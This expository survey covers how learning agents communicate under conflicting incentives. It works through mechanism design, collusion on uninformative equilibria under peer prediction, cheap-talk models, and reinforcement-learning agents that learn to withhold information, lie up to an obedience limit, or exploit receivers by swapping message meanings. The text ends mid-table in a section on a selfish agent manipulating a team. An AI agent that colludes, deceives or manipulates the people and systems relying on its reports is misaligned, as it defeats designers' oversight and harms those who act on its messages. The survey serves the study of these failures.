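# Collusion and the incentives for truthful communication among learning agents

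## Private information, messages and the incentive to be truthful

Robots, programs and people who act in the same place usually know different things. A delivery robot on the east side of a town knows which roads there are open, and a robot on the west side does not. Economists call it information asymmetry when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. Agents can share what they know by sending each other messages, and all of them may gain if the messages are true. But each sender chooses its messages to increase its own reward, and sometimes a false message brings a larger reward than a true one.

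Two fields of research address this problem. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules under which self-interested people reveal what they know. Multi-agent learning studies programs that interact and adjust their behaviour by trial and reward. Economists mostly designed their rules for agents who calculate what is best for them. Programs that learn may learn to behave differently, possibly settling into a shared habit of false reporting that benefits them all.

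### Two robots and a bridge

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, belong to different firms and compete for the same jobs. A sees the eastern half of the road network, and B sees the western half. A job worth 10 comes up, and A sees that the bridge on B's usual route is blocked. If A tells B, B takes another road and the two have an even chance of arriving first, so A expects 5. If A lies and says that the bridge is clear, B drives up to it and has to turn back, so A collects the full 10, which is 5 more than it expects from telling the truth.

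Now suppose that B loses 10 in battery and delay when it makes a wasted trip, and that A's firm has a stake in B's firm and so bears a share *c* of that loss. Lying then brings A 10 − 10*c*, while honesty still brings 5, so A does best to tell the truth once *c* is above one half. The incentive changes because A now bears more of the loss its lie causes B, not because either robot has become more honest by nature.

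The lie that benefits a driver depends on which road the driver wants to use. A driver who wants to use an empty road gains by telling others that it is congested. Koster, Bazzan and Tettamanzi describe the reverse case, in which a driver who knows that the highway is congested and wants to take another road gains by telling everyone else that the highway is clear.

Lin, Kraus and Shavitt (2007), in *On the Benefits of Cheating by Self-Interested Agents in Vehicular Networks*, simulated the first kind of lie in a city centre of 50 junctions and 150 roads. A fifth of the cars passed traffic reports to other cars they met. The liars among them reported heavy traffic on every road still ahead on their own route and told the truth about the rest. They also ignored all reports of heavy traffic, to avoid being misled by each other. A single liar shortened its journeys by about 2 per cent on average,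 but this gain soon vanished as more cars lied. With 100 liars, the liars' own journeys took 26 per cent longer than in a network without lies, and the journeys of the honest cars that exchanged reports took more than twice as long.

Lin and colleagues also modelled how the honest cars and the liars respond to each other. The honest cars choose a cut-off and disregard any reported travel time at or above it. They want it high enough to hear about real jams but low enough to exclude lies. The liars want to report a time just under it. Whenever the honest cars accept a lie, they gain by lowering the cut-off, and the liars then gain by lowering their claims to just below the new one. This can stop only when the cut-off has fallen to the average travel time, and the honest cars then disregard every report of heavy traffic, including the true ones.

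### Signals, strategies and equilibrium

An agent privately observes a signal and sends a message, or report, which need not match it. A strategy is a rule that fixes the message for each possible signal. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) sets out the four possible strategies when the signal has two values. If those values are "clear" and "blocked", the agent can report the signal truthfully, reverse it, always say "clear", or always say "blocked". The paper calls the last two strategies uninformative because a listener learns nothing about the road from them.

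A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Agents with private signals cannot know exactly what the others will send, so they compare strategies by their average reward over the signals the others may have received. An equilibrium under this comparison is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not have a good outcome, as the example of the cars that ignore all news of traffic jams shows.

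A designer who wants true reports can attach rewards to them. In 1960 Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who founded mechanism design, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's economics prize, the theory became widely applicable only after 1972, when Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if an agent does best by reporting truthfully. This definition doesn't specify what the other agents are doing, which matters a great deal.

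### Truth in any company, and truth in honest company

Write *x* for an agent's true signal, *x′* for any other signal it could report, *r* for the reports of the others, and *u*(report, *r*; *x*) for the agent's reward. The strong form of incentive compatibility, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, states in much this way, is

*u*(*x*, *r*; *x*) ≥ *u*(*x′*, *r*; *x*) for every *x*, *x′* and *r*.

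Truthful reporting is then a dominant strategy, which means it is best whatever the others report. The weak form, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires the inequality to hold only on average over *r*, and only when the others report truthfully.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found rules of the strong kind in the early 1970s, for projects that benefit several people. Suppose the two robots' owners are deciding whether to clear the bridge, which would cost 100. Each reports what a clear bridge is worth to it. If the reports add up to more than 100, the work goes ahead and each owner pays 100 minus what the other reported. If B's owner reports 70, A's owner pays 30. If the bridge is worth 40 to A's owner, reporting the truth gets the work done and leaves A's owner 10 better off. Reporting less would not lower the payment and could stop the work. If the bridge is worth only 20 to A's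 owner, an exaggeration that got the work approved would leave A's owner 10 worse off. An owner's report affects whether the work goes ahead but not how much that owner pays if it does, so telling the truth is best even if the other owner lies.

This protects the designer against each owner acting alone, but not against both acting together. Suppose the bridge is worth 40 to A's owner and 70 to B's. If they report truthfully, they pay 30 and 60, and the designer has to cover the remaining 10. The Academy names this failure to balance the budget as the main drawback of such rules. Each owner's exaggeration lowers only the other's bill, so if both report 100, neither pays anything and the designer pays for the whole bridge.

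The weak form is easier to achieve, but it leaves more room for collusion. Suppose both robots now pass the same bridge every day. The bridge is clear on half of the days, and the robots' imperfect sensors agree on 80 per cent of clear days and 80 per cent of blocked days. The designer cannot see the bridge and pays each robot 1 whenever the two reports match. This is the crudest version of peer prediction, in which a designer pays agents according to how their reports compare. The table gives each robot's average daily pay, which is the same for both.

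| A's strategy | B truthful | B reverses | B always "clear" | B always "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverses | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "clear" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "blocked" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If B is truthful, A earns 0.8 by telling the truth and at most 0.5 with any other strategy. The rule is therefore incentive-compatible in the weak sense, and it is an equilibrium for both robots to be truthful. But every other cell on the diagonal is also an equilibrium. If B always says "clear", A can do no better than to say "clear" too, whatever its sensor shows. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports no longer depend on what the robots observed. Here each robot earns a quarter more than it would if both were truthful, and the designer learns nothing about the bridge.

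Better payment rules can change the numbers in the table, but multiple equilibria are a general problem. Under the revelation principle, a standard result, a designer can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with one that asks the agents for their signals. The new mechanism applies each agent's old strategy to the signal it reports, so an agent that had no reason to change its message before has no reason to misport its signal now. This guarantees a truthful equilibrium, but as Novikov points out, there may be others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the buyer's is higher. It has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the most efficient trade that private information allows to no gains from trade.

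### Learning agents and regret

An equilibrium is a state in which agents could settle. Feng and colleagues object that equilibrium analysis does not explain how agents who act independently all arrive at the same equilibrium. Kandasamy tells students in *Learning in Games* that, in practice, players rarely solve for equilibria explicitly.

A learning agent changes its strategy in response to reward, and it can do this without a model of the other agents or a concept of equilibrium. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret Minimization, and Equilibria*, describe a simple rule for doing so, called Randomized Weighted Majority. The agent starts by giving each strategy a weight of 1. After each round, it cuts the weight of every strategy that would have failed in that round, say by 10 per cent, and then picks its next strategy at random in proportion to the weights.

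In this example, B happens to report "clear" on each of three days at the bridge. The last four columns show what A would have earned with each strategy.

| Day | A's signal | B's report | Truthful | Reverses | Always "clear" | Always "blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | "clear" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | blocked | "clear" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | clear | "clear" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

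The weights are now 0.9 for truth, 0.81 for reversal, 1 for always "clear" and about 0.73 for always "blocked". On the fourth day, A has a 29 per cent chance of choosing always "clear" and a 26 per cent chance of choosing truth. The difference is small after three days, but it grows if B keeps acting the same way.

Regret measures how well an agent has learned. Its most common form, which Blum and Mansour call external regret, is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned over the same rounds. If A reported truthfully on all three days, it earned 2. The best fixed strategy, always reporting "clear", would have earned 3, so A's regret is 1, or one third per day.

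A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret approaches zero, or falls below it, as the rounds go on. With a suitably chosen cut to the weights, Randomized Weighted Majority achieves this against any sequence of events. Its expected regret over *T* rounds with *N* strategies is at most 2√(*T* ln *N*). With four strategies, this bound is about 0.24 per round after 100 rounds and 0.024 after 10,000. The rule requires the rewards that the unused strategies would have earned, which A can work out here from its own signal and B's report. Blum and Mansour also show how to convert such rules for agents that see only the reward of the strategy they used.

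Regret does not measure truthfulness, and a robot that said "clear" on all three days would have none. The calculation also assumes that B would have sent the same reports whatever A did, although B may be learning too. What A learns to do depends on how often B is truthful. Suppose B is truthful on a fraction *p* of days, chosen at random, and says "clear" regardless on the others. Being truthful then gives A an average reward of 0.5 + 0.3*p*, and always saying "clear" gives it 1 − 0.5*p*. Truthfulness gives the higher reward only if *p* is above 0.625. Below that, a robot that follows its rewards gradually becomes less truthful, which gives B less reason to stay truthful.

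### When nobody is in charge

The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes real cases of false traffic reports. Residents reported imaginary wrecks and speed traps on their own streets to the navigation app Waze, hoping to send through traffic elsewhere. Some neighbours filed the same false report together to make it more credible. The tactic did not work for long, and the app shut out one man in Maryland after two weeks of false reports. Waze collects data from every driver who is logged on, and its spokeswoman said that the next ten people to pass a fake accident would report that it was not there.

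Waze has a centre that gathers everyone's data and can expel a liar. In a decentralised system, no party sees the truth or controls all the agents. The cars that Lin and colleagues simulated were in this position and had to rely on each other's reports. The agents in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) are in the same position. They train models together by exchanging gradients, the numerical corrections that each computes from its own data, and an agent can distort its gradients to serve itself. The paper proposes a system of payments to counter this, but it secures only the weak form of incentive compatibility, and only approximately, so an agent can still gain a small amount by lying while the others are truthful. The paper does not attempt the strong form, partly because no central coordinator exists to gather the agents' true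 information.

Decentralised settings thus push designers towards the form of incentive compatibility that allows other equilibria, and learning agents move towards whatever behaviour brings higher rewards. If a designer rewards truthful messages, can learning agents earn more by coordinating on false ones? Feng and colleagues gave the first theoretical treatment of how learning agents behave under peer prediction, for two agents with yes-or-no signals. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents and defeats the purpose of the rules, and it can begin without an agreement. In the three days at the bridge, A began to favour "clear" using only its own signals and B's reports.

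## Cheap talk between learning agents whose interests differ

This section covers how truthfully self-interested agents communicate when no designer rewards them for telling the truth. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send, not binding and impossible to check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which one agent has private information and another acts on what the first tells it.

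### A sender with a bias

Suppose robot A can see how congested a shared road is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robot B knows only that every level is equally likely. A sends B a message, and B decides what share of its deliveries to send another way. B does best when that share equals the congestion. A uses the road too, so it would like B to divert somewhat more. Write *x* for the congestion (the state), *y* for B's choice (the action) and *b* for the extra amount that A wants (the bias). The rewards are

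B, the receiver: −(*y* − *x*)²

A, the sender: −(*y* − *x* − *b*)²

The message appears in neither formula. It matters only if it changes what B does.

Suppose *b* = 0.1 and B believes every message. When the congestion is 0.4, A wants B to choose 0.5, so A reports 0.5. B can correct for this by subtracting 0.1 from every report, but then A does best to add 0.2. If any code let B work out the exact state from each message, B would choose *y* = *x*, and A would gain by sending the message for a state 0.1 higher. So honest reporting is not an equilibrium, and neither is any other code that reveals the exact state.

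A vaguer language can last. Suppose A says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at *t*. B's best choice is the middle of the range it has heard, which is *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". At the cut-off A must be indifferent between the two words, so the action it wants there, *t* + 0.1, has to lie halfway between B's two choices:

*t* + 0.1 = *t*/2 + 1/4

This gives *t* = 0.3, and B chooses 0.15 or 0.65. When the congestion is exactly 0.3, A would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A prefers 0.15 when the congestion is below the cut-off and 0.65 when it is above, so it has no reason to use the wrong word.

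With more messages, the same calculation makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale, so at most two messages can carry meaning. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only which range contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

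Whatever the bias, there is a babbling equilibrium, in which A's messages are unrelated to the state and B ignores them. A can't gain by changing its messages if B ignores them, and B loses nothing by ignoring messages that carry no information. B therefore chooses 0.5 every time. The bridge example had the same kind of uninformative equilibrium, but here both robots are worse off for it. The table gives their average losses at a bias of 0.1.

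| What B learns | B's average loss | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact state | 0 | 0.010 |

A's loss is always *b*² larger than B's, because a receiver who understands the language is right on average and never gives A the extra 0.1. A's temptation to exaggerate only makes B less well informed, which raises both their losses. Before seeing the road, A would choose to commit to honesty, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

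Sobel and Crawford also showed, under further assumptions, that the equilibrium with the most ranges gives both sides their highest expected payoff, as judged before the sender sees the state. If agents coordinate on it, the receiver does better the closer their interests are. This depends on the agents coordinating, and finding a good equilibrium is hard in general. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that even approximating the sender's best equilibrium payoff is NP-hard when there are many states and many actions, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. It seems unwise to assume that agents will have found a good equilibrium in advance.

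### A sender that learns from reward

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the calculating sender with a program that learns. They have in mind services such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to its hosts and could learn from how they respond.

Their sender uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*x*, *m*) of the reward for sending message *m* in state *x*. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

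new *Q*(*x*, *m*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*x*, *m*) + *α* × reward

The learning rate *α* was 0.05 in the simulations. The sender favours messages with high estimates but also tries others. How often it does so depends on a setting called the temperature. At a high temperature the sender chooses almost at random, and the temperature falls as learning goes on. The sender also picks one message in a thousand completely at random, however much it has learned. The receiver in the main model does not need to learn, because it knows the sender's current habits, including the random messages. It responds to each message with the average of the states in which the sender sends it, and does not try to train the sender.

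Calvano and colleagues first set the bias to zero. Full honesty and babbling are then both equilibria, but a learner that starts out babbling doesn't stay there. Suppose the sender's estimate for one message rises slightly by chance in state 0.9. The sender then uses this message a little more often in that state, so the receiver's response to it moves from 0.5 towards 0.9. This raises the sender's reward in that state, so it uses the message even more. In low states the same message now brings a worse response than the others, so the sender stops using it there, and the message comes to indicate a high state.

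For small amounts of exploration, the researchers proved that any language this learner settles on meets three conditions. States that share a message are neighbours, the middle state has its own message, and adjacent groups of states differ in size by at most one. On a grid of 21 states, the worst such language divides the ten states on each side of the middle into groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest at the ends. This language still achieves 98 per cent of the gain from replacing babbling with full honesty. With more states, the guaranteed share rises towards 100 per cent.

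The simulations matched the bound. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the final share was between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent. Runs that started from full honesty ended between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent, so the learner gave up a little honesty even though honesty was best for everyone.

Exploration is the reason. Suppose an otherwise honest sender picks 10 per cent of its messages at random. A receiver that hears "0.1" has to allow for the chance that the message is random, so it chooses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. In state 0.1 the sender does better to say "0.05", to which the receiver responds with 0.095. This exaggeration merges states near the ends of the scale. The merging starts early in training, when exploration is heavy, and can persist after exploration has almost stopped. When the researchers lowered the temperature very slowly, the learner nearly always ended up fully honest.

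### Why a biased sender never settles

Calvano and colleagues proved that if the same learner settles when there is a bias, it must settle close to an equilibrium. They also proved that every equilibrium is unstable under learning once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. With a bias that large, the language therefore keeps changing for ever.

The two-word language shows why. A has many possible messages but needs only "low" and "high", so it sends the others only when it explores. Those messages are random and carry no information about the congestion, so B responds to them by choosing 0.5. Suppose the congestion is 0.4. A wants B to choose 0.5, but "high" leads B to choose 0.65. An unused message leads B to choose exactly 0.5, and A eventually discovers this by exploring. Ordinary equilibrium theory avoids the problem by letting B treat an unused message as if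 it were "low" or "high", but a receiver that knows these messages come from random exploration can't do that.

Using the spare messages as synonyms does not help either. If two messages both mean "high", a chance difference in how A uses them gives one a slightly higher meaning. A then begins to favour that message in states where a higher action would be better for A, which widens the difference in meaning.

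Simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 produced a regular cycle, which the researchers compare to an escalator. States near the top of the scale shared one or more stable messages. In lower states, the sender's messages at any moment were close to fully honest, but the sender kept switching to the message for a higher state. If the sender in state 0.2 starts using the message for 0.3, the receiver's response to that message falls, and the sender in state 0.3 switches to a higher one. Eventually the sender uses the lowest message only by chance, so the receiver's response to it returns to about 0.5. The sender then starts using it for states near the middle, and the cycle repeats.

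Both sides earned more on average than in the best static equilibrium. They have the same interest in information, as the table of losses shows, and the receiver in this model always knows what each message currently means. The receiver therefore benefits from a finer language even if that language will soon be out of date. Calvano and colleagues proved that the language cannot settle, but the evidence for higher payoffs comes from simulation.

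Economists also look for rewards above the equilibrium level when they test pricing programs for collusion. Those programs react to past prices, whereas this sender has no memory of past moves, and its gain does not reduce the receiver's reward.

Lowering the temperature slowly helped when interests were aligned, but here, the more slowly it fell, the worse the final cycle eventually became for the sender. A designer who does not know whether the two sides' interests differ therefore has no exploration schedule that is safe in both cases.

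### When the receiver has to learn too

*Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) models the sender and receiver as Q-learners with the same learning rate and exploration schedule. Neither remembers earlier rounds. The state takes one of six values, the sender has six messages, and the receiver has eleven actions. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

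Every run converged, most of them to an equilibrium. When the learners did not reach one, neither could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its strategy. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium on this grid. Below 0.1, full honesty is an equilibrium, but the learners were fully honest only when the bias was nearly zero. Longer exploration generally brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

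These learners revealed less than people, who in laboratory versions of the game tend to reveal more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. The good result also does not automatically extend to more complex programs. Condorelli and Furlan describe most earlier findings on machine-learning agents with conflicting interests as negative.

In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, while the sender earned more than under babbling. No equilibrium allows this outcome. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that ties between the receiver's best actions play a part.

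On a grid of six states, the instability theorem of Calvano and colleagues applies to every bias above 0.1, the range in which Condorelli and Furlan found stable languages. Unused messages probably explain the difference. In Condorelli and Furlan's model, exploration fades out, so the sender stops sending those messages and the receiver stops revising its response to them. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the sender spare messages, it learned to avoid them, and the receiver's responses gave it no reason to use them again. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the sender never stops sending occasional random messages and the receiver always interprets them correctly, so in the middle states the sender can always switch to another message.

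### A sender that plans ahead

Both Q-learning senders look only at the reward for the current message. A sender with foresight could be honest now so that the receiver believes it later. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a sender that can plan this way and a receiver that learns from past rounds, in games with finitely many states and actions.

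Lin and Chen compare cheap talk with Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender publicly commits to a rule for its messages before it sees the state. In cheap talk, the sender cannot commit. They showed that this difference matters much less when the receiver learns. If the receiver is a no-regret learner for each message it may hear, the sender can follow the same rule in every round, and the receiver gradually learns to respond almost as well as if it had known the rule from the start. The sender's average payoff then comes close to what it would have earned by committing, and the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the receiver's average regret.

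In the example of the two robots, with a fine grid of congestion levels, this would make honesty worthwhile for A. If A reports truthfully for long enough, B learns to act on the reports, and A's average loss approaches 0.010, compared with 0.041 under the two-word language.

In other games the most profitable rule includes lies. Lin and Chen use a standard example in which a sender always wants the receiver to accept an offer. The receiver gains 1 by accepting a good offer, loses 1 by accepting a bad one and gets nothing if it refuses. Suppose 30 per cent of offers are good. In a one-off conversation the sender would call every offer good, and the receiver would refuse them all. But a patient sender can recommend all the good offers and slightly less than three sevenths of the bad ones. Just over half of the recommended offers are then good, so a receiver that learns from experience keeps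 accepting them. It ends up accepting almost 60 per cent of all offers, compared with 30 per cent if the sender were always honest.

How much such a sender can gain depends on how the receiver learns. The regret defined earlier compares the receiver's rewards with those of a fixed response to each message. Swap regret is stricter because it also compares them with what the receiver would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first. The sender cannot average much more than its commitment payoff against a receiver with low swap regret, even if it knows the learning rule and sees the receiver's strategy before each round.

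Many common no-regret rules give no such protection, including the multiplicative-weights family to which Randomized Weighted Majority belongs. These rules favour the actions that have earned the most in total, so a sender can use a message consistently until the receiver relies on it, then change what it means. In Lin and Chen's example, the sender uses two messages consistently for the first half of the rounds and then swaps their meanings. After one message, the receiver keeps taking the action that used to be right until nearly the end, while after the other it switches to a safe action, which is what the sender wanted in that state.

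The models differ in how fast the sender and receiver learn. Calvano and colleagues' receiver adapts immediately, and they show that their results also hold for a receiver that learns, provided it learns much faster than the sender. Condorelli and Furlan's agents learn at the same pace. In Lin and Chen's model, the receiver has to learn but the sender does not. Nobody has settled what happens when both learn and the sender is faster, though Calvano and colleagues conjecture that the sender would communicate less and might end up babbling.

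Equilibrium theory alone therefore cannot predict whether learners will be honest. At a bias of 0.1, the two robots could settle on babbling or on a language of two words. Whether they reach either equilibrium depends on how fast each learns, whether exploration ever stops and how far ahead the sender looks.

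## How learned communication fails without any collusion

Learning agents can fail to communicate truthfully, or at all, without colluding. In the failures listed here, either nobody benefits or one agent benefits by acting alone. A designer who finds agents' reports useless must rule out these failures before concluding that the agents colluded.

| Failure | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
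| Poor code | The sender uses one message for situations that call for different actions | Nobody |
| Ignored messages | Messages carry information, but the listener acts as if it had not received them | Nobody |
| Withholding | An agent keeps useful information to itself | The agent that withholds |
| Deception | A sender misleads a listener that relies on its messages | The sender |
| Manipulation of a team | One selfish member misleads agents that cooperate with each other | The selfish member |
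| Free-riding | An agent uses what others have found out and does not do its share of the searching | The free-rider |

### Poor codes

Two agents that always receive the same reward have no reason to lie to each other, but they may still settle on a poor code. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) studies a sender that sees one of several states and a receiver that sees only the sender's message and chooses an action. Each agent learns only from its own experience. The table gives the shared payoffs in one of the games where the learners had the most trouble finding the best policy.

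| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.012 | 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.391 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The best policy is to take action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the other two states, so the sender needs only two messages. But a receiver with no information about the state does best with action 3, which gives an average reward of 0.741. Once the receiver settles on action 3, the sender gains nothing by using different messages for different states. The receiver then has little incentive to switch, since in states 1 and 2 the reward for action 3 is only 0.001 lower than for the best action. Bhatt and Buro suspect that this feedback loop explains most of the poor codes they saw.

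Bhatt and Buro tested a range of learning methods, including ordinary Q-learning, on 1,000 random games with three states and 1,000 with 32 states. The standard methods often missed the best policy. The researchers then changed how the sender picks its message. For each message, the new sender calculates how likely its actual state would seem to a listener who knew the sender's habits, then sends the message that makes that state seem most likely. If a message already stands for another state, an unused message identifies the current state better, so the sender switches to it. With this rule and a Q-learning receiver, nearly every run reached the best policy.

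Poor codes reduced rewards only slightly in the random games. Even in the three small games where the learners earned least, they averaged about 90 per cent of the maximum. The reduction was larger in Treasure Hunt, a game that Eccles and colleagues introduced in 2019. One agent can easily see which of four tunnels holds the treasure but cannot reach it, so the other may have to search every tunnel unless the first tells it where to go. Without communication, a pair earns at most 13 per game. Only 5 of 12 pairs earned more than that with ordinary training, compared with 11 of 12 with the new sender rule.

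Eccles and colleagues reported 14 successes in 50 runs with ordinary training, and 42 in 50 when they rewarded the sender for informative messages. When Bhatt and Buro repeated the second experiment, all 12 pairs succeeded and earned more than pairs using Bhatt and Buro's own rule. They attributed the differences to the number of runs and the length of training. The exact success rates are therefore uncertain, but both groups found that ordinary training often fails and that pushing the sender to be informative helps. Both the reward and Bhatt and Buro's rule assume that the sender wants to be understood by the receiver.

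### Messages that nobody uses

An informative message is useless if the listener ignores it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do, from positive listening, where a message changes what the other agent does. They found that agents can learn to signal even when the other agent doesn't listen.

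In one experiment, two agents with partly conflicting interests saw a table of both agents' payoffs, which were drawn at random each round. They exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. After training, an agent's message helped to predict its next action. In games with two actions per agent, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202, where zero would mean that the message didn't help. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original messages could not have influenced the other agent, yet the mutual information was almost the same, at 0.198.

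The agents' design caused this, because each agent used a single neural network, with shared layers, to choose both its action and its message. To choose actions well, the network had to sort situations by the action they called for, and the messages came to reflect this sorting by accident. Even when the researchers did not train the part that produced messages, the figure was 0.171. It fell to 0.028 when they gave the agents separate networks for actions and messages.

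To test whether the listener used the message, Lowe and colleagues changed the message, kept everything else fixed and checked whether the listener became more likely to choose a different action. The message had almost no effect in 89 per cent of the games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight. They advise against testing this by switching off the channel after training, because a neural network may do worse on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

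These listeners had little to learn from the messages. Both agents could see all the payoffs, and a separate program predicted an agent's action about as well without its message as with it. So the experiment doesn't show that agents ignore private information they need, but it does show that a pattern in the messages is weak evidence of communication. Anyone who looks for collusion in agents' messages faces the same problem, because two agents may appear to share a secret code when neither responds to the other.

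### Withholding as interests diverge

Early machine-learning research on competing agents found only failures to communicate. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, showed that agents trained with standard learning methods can learn to communicate if their interests overlap enough. In their game, the sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, a fixed angle apart. The sender knows where its target is and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the distance, in degrees, between that point and its own target.

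The angle between the targets corresponds to the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model. If the receiver learns nothing, each agent loses 90 degrees on average. If the sender reveals everything, the receiver hits its own target and the sender's loss equals the bias. The sender therefore does better with full honesty than with silence if the bias is below 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the targets are opposite each other, so any gain for the receiver is an equal loss for the sender. The learners passed on less information as the bias grew, and almost none once it reached 120 degrees.

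Noukhovitch and colleagues also revisited a negotiation game that Cao and colleagues had studied in 2018. They could not reproduce the earlier results and published a correction. When agents could hide their proposals from each other, the negotiator that had come to dominate the game hid all of its proposals. A designer who only checks whether messages are true will not notice an agent withholding information in this way.

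Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, in which one agent uses messages to gain at the other's expense. A receiver could in principle protect itself from manipulation by learning to ignore messages, but learners do not always do so. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver, for example, earned less than it would have by ignoring every message.

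### How much a sender can lie and still be believed

A receiver soon learns to ignore a sender that always lies. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained senders to lie only as much as they could without being ignored. Information design is the study of how an agent can influence others by choosing what to reveal to them.

Lin, Li and colleagues' main example has the same structure as Lin and Chen's game of good and bad offers. A professor writes recommendation letters to a company for students. One third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The professor earns 1 for every student the company hires, while the company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. They compare three policies for the professor.

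| The professor's letters | Professor's average reward per student | Company's average reward per student |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Are honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all strong students and just under half of the weak ones | Just under 2/3 | Just above 0 |

If the professor recommends a share *q* of the weak students, the company earns 1/3 − 2*q*/3 by hiring everyone with a recommendation. It has a reason to follow the letters only if this is at least zero, so *q* can be at most one half. Economists call this limit an obedience constraint, meaning that the receiver must do at least as well by following the advice as by doing anything else.

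Lin and Chen's sender followed a fixed rule while the receiver learned. When both sides learn, communication can fail to develop at all. Lin, Li and colleagues first used ordinary policy-gradient learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that brought high rewards. The professor's early letters were almost random, so the company learned to ignore them, and the two ended up in a babbling equilibrium, earning nothing.

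With an older method called DIAL, the professor learned to write honest letters. DIAL passes the receiver's learning signals back to the sender, which in effect trains the sender to be helpful. The paper's own method penalises the sender during training whenever it breaks the obedience constraint. With this method, the professor learned to recommend the strong students and some of the weak ones, and earned more than with either of the other methods.

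Letters that satisfy the constraint are worth following, but they can still be false, and almost all the benefit can go to the professor. A company that plans ahead might refuse to hire anyone until the letters become more honest. Lin, Li and colleagues therefore tried requiring that the company gain a minimum amount by listening, and the professor became more honest as they raised this minimum. In the arithmetic above, a required gain of 0.1 per student would limit the professor to recommending 35 per cent of the weak students.

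In a second game, the receiver searched a grid for a green apple it could not see, while the sender earned a reward only if the receiver reached a red one. The sender also needed to account during training for how its messages affected the receiver's choices. This requires access to the receiver's policy, and the constraint requires an estimate of the receiver's rewards. A developer who trains both agents in a simulation has both, but a firm whose robot talks to a competitor's robot usually does not.

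### One selfish member in a team

Agents trained to cooperate have had no reason to learn to discount each other's messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested whether a selfish agent could exploit this. They first trained a team whose members each combined their own observations with messages from nearby agents. The messages were strings of numbers, and the team learned what to put in them. They then replaced one member with a new agent and trained it to maximize only its own reward while the rest of the team stayed fixed.

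The experiments used three tasks. In coverage, six agents explored an area, and each earned a reward for every cell it reached first. In split coverage, only cells in the right half counted. In path planning, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other. The table gives the average return per agent.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
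| **Selfish agent cannot send messages** | | | |
| Rest of the team | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Selfish agent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| **Selfish agent can send messages** | | | |
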